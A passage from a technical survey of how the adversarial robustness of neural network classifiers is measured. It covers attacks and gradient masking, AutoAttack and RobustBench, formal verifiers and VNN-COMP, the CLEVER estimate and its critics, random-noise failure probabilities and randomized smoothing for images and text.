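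It is a warning sign of masking if a single large gradient step beats many small ones, or if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. Another is a success rate that does not approach 100% as the allowed radius grows, since a large enough perturbation can turn any image into another. An attack that shows none of these signs may still be weak. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and seeks a score that would detect it without a new attack for every defence.

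### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When researchers each chose their own attack, number of steps and number of restarts, their robust accuracies were hard to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes.
- Targeted APGD-DLR pushes the input towards particular wrong classes. Its loss divides a difference between scores by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 300 has no effect.
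- Targeted FAB looks for a minimal perturbation.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on more than 50 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% on this list with a large adversarially trained network, and Amini and colleagues raised the accuracy to 75.28% by adding an operation called MeanSparse to that network. Both versions classify about 94% of unaltered images correctly.

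A fixed attack is convenient, but designers can tune a defence to it, deliberately or not. RobustBench therefore excludes models that are random, contain an optimization loop or generally have zero gradients, and it accepts lower figures from attacks tailored to a particular model. MeanSparse shows why tailored attacks are still needed. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, which also removes their gradient. A standard attack could be too weak against this sort of change, though that doesn't mean the 75.28% is wrong.

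The right target for robust accuracy may not be 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would classify only about 90% of such attacked images correctly, because some no longer match their original labels. Robust accuracy counts a changed answer on these images as an error, even if the new answer is reasonable.

### Proving that no failure exists

The simplest proof follows a range of values through the network. Take the toy network at (1, 2) again and let each input change by up to 0.6, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6:

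1. The inputs lie in the ranges x₁ from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from 1.4 to 2.6.
2. Their sum is between 1.8 and 4.2, and their difference x₁ − x₂ is between −2.2 and 0.2.
3. After ReLU, the first neuron is between 1.8 and 4.2 and the second is between 0 and 0.2.
4. The score of A is therefore at least 1.8, and the score of B, which doubles the second neuron, is at most 0.4.

A has the higher score everywhere in this region, so the network is robust there. With a radius of 1, the same steps give only a lower bound of 1 for A and an upper bound of 2 for B, which don't establish which score is higher. A's score reaches 1 only at the input (0, 1), and B's reaches 2 only at (2, 1). Interval bounds are too loose because they combine these two extremes, even though no single input produces both.

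**Linear bounds** keep some of the connection between the neurons. With radius 1, the input z to the second neuron is between −3 and 1. Its output is then at most (z + 3)/4, the height of the straight line from (−3, 0) to (1, 1). Putting this into the margin gives

A − B ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.5.

The right-hand side is at least 0 for all the allowed inputs, and ties go to A, so the answer cannot change.

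**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases where the bounds are still too loose. At radius 1.2, linear bounds fail, so the method considers separately the cases where the second neuron is inactive and active. If it is inactive, B is 0 and A is at least 0.6. If it is active, the margin is exactly −x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 0.2. A wins in both cases. At radius 1.3, the active case contains the counterexample (2.3, 0.7).

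| Method | Largest ℓ∞ radius it proves at (1, 2) |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.83 |
| Linear bounds | 1.00 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 1.25, the true radius |

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these ideas on graphics processors. A ReLU neuron also needs a line below its output, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier adjusts each slope α to get the tightest bound. The β stands for multipliers that enforce the condition of each split, such as z ≥ 0. The verifier also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

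### The cost of a complete proof

Each split can double the computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that for ReLU networks it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output.

A network can encode a logic problem with a few neurons. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. For a condition such as "a or b or c", relu(1 − a − b − c) is zero only if at least one of the three is true. Adding up such terms gives a network whose output can reach zero exactly when all the conditions can hold at once. Finding an input that makes the output zero therefore solves 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a related construction to test verifiers on 100 formulas with known answers.

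Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network once, but no known proof system gives a comparably short proof of robustness for every robust network. None can unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Froese and colleagues show that even for networks with few inputs, listing all the linear regions is close to the best possible way to verify robustness in the worst case, as it is for computing the Lipschitz constant.

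The annual competition VNN-COMP shows which problems verifiers are run on in practice. In 2026 it had thirteen tools and 3,618 tasks, each with its own time limit.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
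| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average |

Some of the tasks for the largest network change only a single pixel, which makes its size less impressive. The transformers have two or three layers and use batch normalization, which is easier to verify than the usual layer normalization.

α,β-CROWN came first. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with an AI coding assistant. A correct result earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, since a verifier that sometimes "proves" false statements is of little use. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, deliberately includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Like Lipschitz certificates, even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it can disagree with the deployed network very close to a boundary.

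The share of tasks that a tool solves in the competition does not measure robust accuracy. For the transformers, for example, the benchmark's organizers removed most images that an attack could fool and those that a simple method could verify, leaving the hard ones in between. Kaulen obtained a more representative figure by running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 tasks. It ran for almost 35 days of computing time on the other 2,994 without reaching an answer.

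Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, another benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. One way is to replace a value z that is always positive with relu(z − t) − relu(t − z) + t, which always equals z. If t lies within the range of z, the verifier now has two neurons that may be on or off instead of one that is always on. The radius a verifier can prove in a given time may therefore fall, even though the true radius stays the same.

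### Estimating the lower bound by sampling

CLEVER avoids the cost of a proof by estimating the local Lipschitz constant from samples. For a predicted class c and a rival class j, let g be the difference between their scores. Weng and colleagues start from the local certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko, which requires the largest gradient of g within a chosen distance R. (For an ℓp radius, the gradient's length has to be measured in the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.) CLEVER estimates that largest gradient as follows:

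1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the input and compute the length of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 lengths.
3. Repeat this 500 times, giving 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative probability is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a and 1 above it, so a is the highest value that can occur.
5. Divide the margin g(x) by the fitted a, and cap the result at R.

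For an untargeted score, CLEVER repeats the calculation for every rival class and takes the smallest result. On ResNet-50, one batch of 1,024 points took 5 seconds, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for each rival class of each image. Weng and colleagues found that 50 to 100 batches were usually enough.

The reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a non-degenerate distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. This justification doesn't strictly hold for ReLU networks, because their gradient takes only finitely many values. With enough samples, the maximum equals the largest value exactly, so the rescaled distribution has no such limit. The fit is better seen as an approximation that worked on the tested networks, where a statistical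 test failed to reject it for at least 93% of the images in every setting.

A more practical problem is that random points rarely land near the worst direction. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, almost all the volume of a ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.99 from its centre. The experiments use R = 5, so practically every sample is that far from the image, while the known failures are less than 1 away in particular directions. If a steep region fills a ten-millionth of the ball, there is a 95% probability that all 512,000 samples miss it, and the fitted curve cannot be used to detect the miss.

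Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks. The following averages are for a randomly chosen target class. A valid lower bound can't exceed the distance at which an attack succeeded.

| Network | ℓ2, CW attack | ℓ2, CLEVER | ℓ∞, I-FGSM attack | ℓ∞, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 2.005 | 1.227 | 0.264 | 0.088 |
| MNIST, 7 layers, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 0.238 | 0.187 |
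| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

On most networks, CLEVER's score was below the distance found by the attack, as it should be. But on the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, its average ℓ2 score was a third higher than the average distance at which CW found failures, so it was too high for at least some images. On Inception-v3, the score was too high for 23% of images. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the easiest target class, the average score was 0.599, more than twice the attack's 0.262. Weng and colleagues write that CLEVER is smaller "in most cases", which is accurate but omits how large the exceptions are.

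Bounded ReLU stops growing above a limit, so its gradient there is zero. This may explain the high scores, since a sample that lands on a flat part contributes a low gradient. The score on that network was also more sensitive to the number of samples than the scores on the other networks.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. His example rounds every input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to an ordinary network. The resulting function is flat almost everywhere, so all the sampled gradients are zero, and so is CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant. On the toy network at (1, 2), this rounding changes the ℓ2 radius of 1.58 by less than 0.006, but with R = 5 the CLEVER score is 5.

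A staircase is not Lipschitz, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow made the function Lipschitz by replacing the jumps with steep ramps, but the samples can still miss ramps that are narrow enough. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹⁰ of each step, there is a 96% chance that all 512,000 samples for a 784-pixel MNIST image miss every ramp. The true Lipschitz constant is then enormous, so an exact Lipschitz certificate would be valid but tiny. CLEVER's score is wrongly large because its samples missed the ramps.

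Goodfellow also pointed out that the finite precision of computer numbers can unintentionally turn a smooth function into a step function. CLEVER does not detect when this happens, so a good score may come from either a robust network or a failed estimate. He therefore distinguished CLEVER's estimate of a bound from an actual bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their own network works. Such a designer can use BPDA to ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two steps that mask gradients:

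| Target class | No extra step | Colours reduced to 3 bits | JPEG compression | CW attack on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, masking the gradients lowered the scores by 19% to 28% instead of raising them. This answers the staircase example, but only for a user who already knows which operation hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had allowed that such a user might get reasonable estimates. Weng and colleagues go too far in claiming that his concerns "can be safely eliminated". BPDA does not detect accidental masking, and the gradient it supplies is that of the network without rounding, so the theorem behind CLEVER no longer applies to the network being tested. The high scores in the original experiments also arose without any rounding.

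The same reply introduces a second version for networks with smooth activations, which accounts for curvature. If the margin is γ, the gradient at the input has length b and the curvature within distance R is at most a, then a perturbation of length r leaves a margin of at least γ − br − ar²/2. Setting this to zero gives a safe radius of (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, again capped at R. Only a has to be estimated by sampling, because b can be computed exactly. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original version and 0.101 for the CW attack. For the other two targets, the new version gave lower averages than the original. The new score is still an estimate, because the samples can miss the point of highest curvature.

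Jordan and Dimakis's comparison with exact Lipschitz constants is consistent with Goodfellow's argument. On their small MNIST networks, CLEVER underestimated the constant so much that the resulting radius was about 1.6 times as large as the certified radius it is meant to approximate.

### How wide the gap is

For the six classifiers that Kaulen tested, the certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Adding the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time gives an upper limit, provided that the verifier proved or disproved robustness for all the others.

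| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
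| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, the robust accuracy of these networks is known to within 1.4 percentage points, so a better attack or verifier could hardly change the result. The MeanSparse network's 75.28% at the same radius is more than twice as high, but it is only an upper limit. The 35% and 75% figures come from networks trained for different purposes, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between attack and proof on one network. Training for certification gives bounds that a verifier can handle, but clean accuracy is then 57% instead of 94%. Choosing a network by certified accuracy alone would therefore favour one that makes many more mistakes on ordinary images, while choosing by AutoAttack would favour one whose robustness nobody can yet prove.

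The gap can also be so wide that we can't tell which of two similar networks is more robust. At 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide version's, but the wide version has more than twice as many undecided images. If at least 87% of those are robust, the wide version is more robust than CNN-7, even if all of CNN-7's undecided images are robust too.

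## Measures based on random perturbations

Attacks give upper bounds on the robustness radius and proofs give lower bounds, but the gap between them can be wide. How often random noise changes the network's output is much easier to measure, because anyone who can run the network can estimate it by sampling noisy inputs.

### The failure probability

The **failure probability** of a network at a given input is the chance that it answers wrongly when random noise is added to that input. The noise comes from a fixed distribution, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every coordinate. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the measure to Webb and colleagues (2018) and counts a failure whenever some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. The chance of no failure is often called *probabilistic robustness*.

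To estimate the failure probability, one runs the network on n noisy copies of the input and divides the number of failures by n. For the toy network at (1, 2), the noise described above causes a failure about once in 1,280 draws, a probability of 0.078%. Eight failures in 10,000 draws would give an estimate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.035% to 0.158%. If n draws produce no failure, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A test of the toy network with 1,000 draws would find no failures 46% of the time, and would then show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.3%.

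The procedure uses only the network's predicted labels, not its weights, gradients or scores, so it works on a network that the evaluator can only query. Gradient masking cannot distort its results. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs or weights.

However, showing that the probability of failure is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. Webb and colleagues reduce the number of draws by working in stages. They estimate how often noise reduces the margin to some intermediate level, then how often it reduces the margin further from there, and multiply the results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against this method because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee. Mu and Lim likewise warn that approximations can miss important failures and so overstate robustness.

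### Why a rare failure can be very close

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each value has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and 0.5 away. The noise crosses it only if the noise's component toward the boundary exceeds 0.5. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any number of dimensions, so 0.5 is five standard deviations, and the probability of crossing is about 3 in 10 million. A typical draw is 11 times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation but harmless, because almost all of its length lies in other directions. Random testing would take about 3.5 million draws on average to find a failure that a gradient attack could find in one step.

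The robustness radius does not determine the failure probability either. With a boundary 0.5 away in both directions along each of the 3,072 coordinates, the radius would still be 0.5, but the failure probability would be 0.18%, about 6,000 times higher.

The failure probability depends on the noise distribution, just as a robustness radius depends on the norm. For the toy network, it is 0.078% under the Gaussian noise, about 6% for points spread evenly within distance 2, and exactly zero for points within distance 1.5. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown.

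Gaussian noise can in principle reach any point, so it would make no sense to require that no draw ever fails. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) instead looks for a safety level that the output meets with probability at least 1 − ε. Similarly, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a network to withstand most perturbations instead of all, because training against the worst case tends to be too conservative.

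### A percentile of the error

Levene and Harris apply random noise to a whole data set at once. Let MSE_ε be the network's mean squared error after one draw of noise for every input. Their measure, **θ-robustness**, is the smallest θ for which

P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

They use α = 0.05, so θ is the 95th percentile of the error. A Monte Carlo estimate follows directly from the definition:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the numerical features of every input.
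2. Compute the mean squared error of the predictions.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the results.

For classifiers, they use the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the right answer. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a completely wrong one.

The 95% refers to repetitions of the whole test, not to individual inputs. On a large data set, the average error hardly changes from one repetition to the next, so θ is close to the ordinary mean error under noise. An input that fails on every draw can go unnoticed in that average.

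Levene and Harris trained one small network on each of five data sets and raised the noise level σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They divide θ by the error without noise and plot the ratio against σ, which gives a *robustness curve*. To summarize each curve, they fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b is the growth rate, and c is the noise level at which the curve is steepest. The fit is very close on all five data sets. They then rescale each curve so that its limits become 0 and 1, and measure how much of the noise range it lies below each of the others. The average is a robustness index, and a higher value is meant to indicate greater robustness. The following results are for noise on every numerical feature, and the fifth column comes from the fitted curves.

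| Data | Examples | Error without noise | σ at which θ is twice that error | θ at σ = 1, as a multiple of that error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rates | 31 | 10.2 | 0.055 | 93 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 31 | 12.8 | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 237 | 0.106 | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
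| MNIST digits | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

The index ranks the cancer death network as the most robust, although its error doubles soonest and grows most. The rescaling causes this because the curve's fitted upper limit is 242 times the error without noise, far above any error in the tested range, which makes even a 93-fold increase look modest. The index describes the shape of a curve and is a poor guide to which network tolerates more noise.

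Dividing by the error without noise can also mislead, because it penalizes accurate networks. The MNIST network's error doubles at σ = 0.15, but only to 0.027, about a quarter of the heart disease network's error without noise. The raw values of θ are easier to interpret when the errors are on the same scale.

For classifiers, Levene and Harris suggest treating the "knee" of the curve, where it bends most before its steepest point, as the limit of acceptable noise. On MNIST, the error at the knee is 2.8 times its original value, and on the breast cancer data the knee is at zero noise. A limit on the error itself, such as twice the original value, seems more useful.

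The tests also compare different data sets, so they don't show whether θ can identify the more robust of two networks trained for the same task, which is the measure's main use. For the two data sets with only 31 examples, Levene and Harris tested the networks on the same data they were trained on. The flu network's only input is described as a time index, but the rates are for 31 countries in a single year, so it is unclear what noise on that input represents.

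### A Lipschitz condition for most pairs

A global Lipschitz constant can be large because of a steep region that real inputs almost never reach. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, therefore require the condition to hold only for most pairs of typical inputs. If x and x′ are independent draws from a distribution D, their condition is

P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

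Setting ε to 0 and r to infinity gives the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The "middle step" function from earlier has a slope of 20 between −0.05 and 0.05 and is flat elsewhere. If the inputs cluster around −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one in 2,000 falls on the steep part. The function can therefore meet the probabilistic condition with k = 1 and a small ε, although its Lipschitz constant is 20.

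Mangal and colleagues want to prove the condition rather than estimate it from samples. They represent D by a generative network, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs such as images of digits. Their algorithm, PROLIP, takes a box of those random numbers and computes a larger box that contains every input the generator can produce from the original box. It then bounds the Lipschitz constant of the tested network within the larger box. If the bound is at most k, the probability of the original box counts towards the proof. They implemented this step but only sketched the search that would combine many boxes into a complete proof.

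The condition on distance makes such a proof hard. If only one pair in a million is close enough and ε is 1%, the proof can leave out at most one in 100 million of all pairs. The result also depends on how closely the generator's outputs match real inputs. The guarantee offers little assurance against attacks, because x and x′ both come from D, which may almost never produce images like those an attacker has altered.

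### Turning votes into a certificate

**Randomized smoothing** uses random noise to certify robustness against worst-case perturbations. It replaces the original classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original on each copy and returns the most common answer. Lécuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this method, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

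Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If the winning class has a vote share of at least p, above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and a proven share of 95%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the radius is 0.82.

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among base classifiers with vote share p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with share p loses at most as many votes, so the certificate holds for a base classifier of any size or design. For the flat boundary at distance 0.5, with σ = 0.1, p is Φ(5) and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is exactly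 0.5.

Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. Levine et al. and Salman et al. later showed that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The certificate is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but the bound comes from the noise, so it avoids the looseness that builds up across layers.

With more than two classes, using the runner-up's share p_B can give a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, this formula can give a positive radius even when the winner has less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 45% and 20%, it gives a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula gives none.

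The exact shares are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on the true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on the share is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

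A common objection to smoothing is the remaining 0.1% chance of error. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take far more noisy copies. The second point is overstated, because with 100,000 unanimous votes, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Keeping the original radius takes twice as many votes.

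### Results on ImageNet

The base classifier must recognize very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do this badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised smoothing* instead puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form a base classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser.

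*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compared this approach with two methods that choose the noise level for each image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with Cohen and colleagues' earlier results for reference.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | – | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
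| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 each. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for their result at radius 2, but with 100,000 votes they could not certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level, so they probably used σ = 1.

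More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. Choosing the noise level σ separately for each image could avoid this trade-off, but a certificate is invalid if a small perturbation can change the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues therefore propose dual smoothing, which uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, dual smoothing beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the plain denoiser with σ = 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5.

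Smoothing also reduces ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the large BEiT classifier is 88.6% accurate without smoothing and 74.4% accurate at radius 0 with denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5. Part of the loss comes from the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser's output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate. They train the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

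The main practical drawback is computation time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, so they tested only 500 images. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days on the same graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of an image, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. A 1-Lipschitz network produces a prediction and a certificate in a single run.

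Denoising can require much more computation. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that DensePure, which denoises in many steps and takes several votes per copy, took 52 minutes to process one ImageNet image. They trained a single network to classify noisy images directly. Compared with Carlini and colleagues' method, this network raised certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and cut computation 85-fold.

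Some faster methods weaken the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a local linear approximation of the network. It reports 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But a linear approximation can miss narrow steep regions, as CLEVER's samples did, so such a figure is only an estimate unless the approximation error has a proven bound.

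### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. The base classifier may have an adversarial example very close to the input, as long as such points are rare enough not to change the vote. Running the base classifier once per image to save time therefore gives no guarantee, even if the smoothed classifier has been certified.

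The two classifiers can give different outputs even without an attack. Suppose the base classifier outputs A for inputs between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. Its robustness radius at 0 is then 1.

| σ | Vote share of A at 0 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none, since the answer is B |

At σ = 1.5, the smoothed classifier never predicts A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that this effect worsens with dimension. For example, if class A fills a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the smoothed classifier fails to predict A even at the centre once σ exceeds about 0.018, because most noisy copies then land outside the ball.

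An average certified radius can hide such failures. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time. With σ = 10 and 100,000 unanimous votes, each correct answer gets a radius of 38, so the average is 3.8 even if wrong answers count as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting how the base classifier's accuracy under noise is distributed across inputs. For each input, this accuracy is one minus the failure probability.

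### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, whose radius must be divided by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the largest ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.9, which covers an ℓ∞ change of only 1.25/255. Certifying 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

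On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best certified accuracy for smoothing at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 in the comparison by Sun, Mao and Vechev was 8.8%, while complete verification certified about 35% at 8/255 for networks trained for that purpose. Smoothing is more competitive at smaller radii. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and smoothing certified 57% at 0.5, compared with 60% to 66% for the verified networks at 2/255.

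Other noise distributions cannot remove this limit in general. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of distributions with fixed noise per pixel, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√d. Cohen and colleagues note that higher resolution can compensate, because larger images tolerate more noise. If every pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 equal pixels, averaging each block reduces the noise fourfold. Both σ and the ℓ2 radius can then be four times as large, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d.

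### Smoothing text and graphs

Gaussian noise cannot be added to words or edges, but a classifier's predictions under other random changes can be put to a vote. *RS-Del* deletes each token independently with probability q and classifies what remains. Suppose an attacker replaces k tokens. With probability qᵏ, the random deletions remove all k of them, and the attack then has no effect on the remaining text. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − qᵏ, and the same bound holds if the attacker inserts or deletes tokens instead. With q = 0.9 and an original share of 95%, five edits leave at least 54% of the votes, so the prediction does not change. Six edits could reduce the share to 48%.

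The drawback is that the base classifier receives only a tenth of the text, about four words of a 40-word news item. This matters less for long inputs. For a malware detector that takes a file's raw bytes as input, *RS-Del* reports 91% certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes. On AG-News, *CERT-ED* typically certifies more edits than LipsLev, although the two count edits differently.

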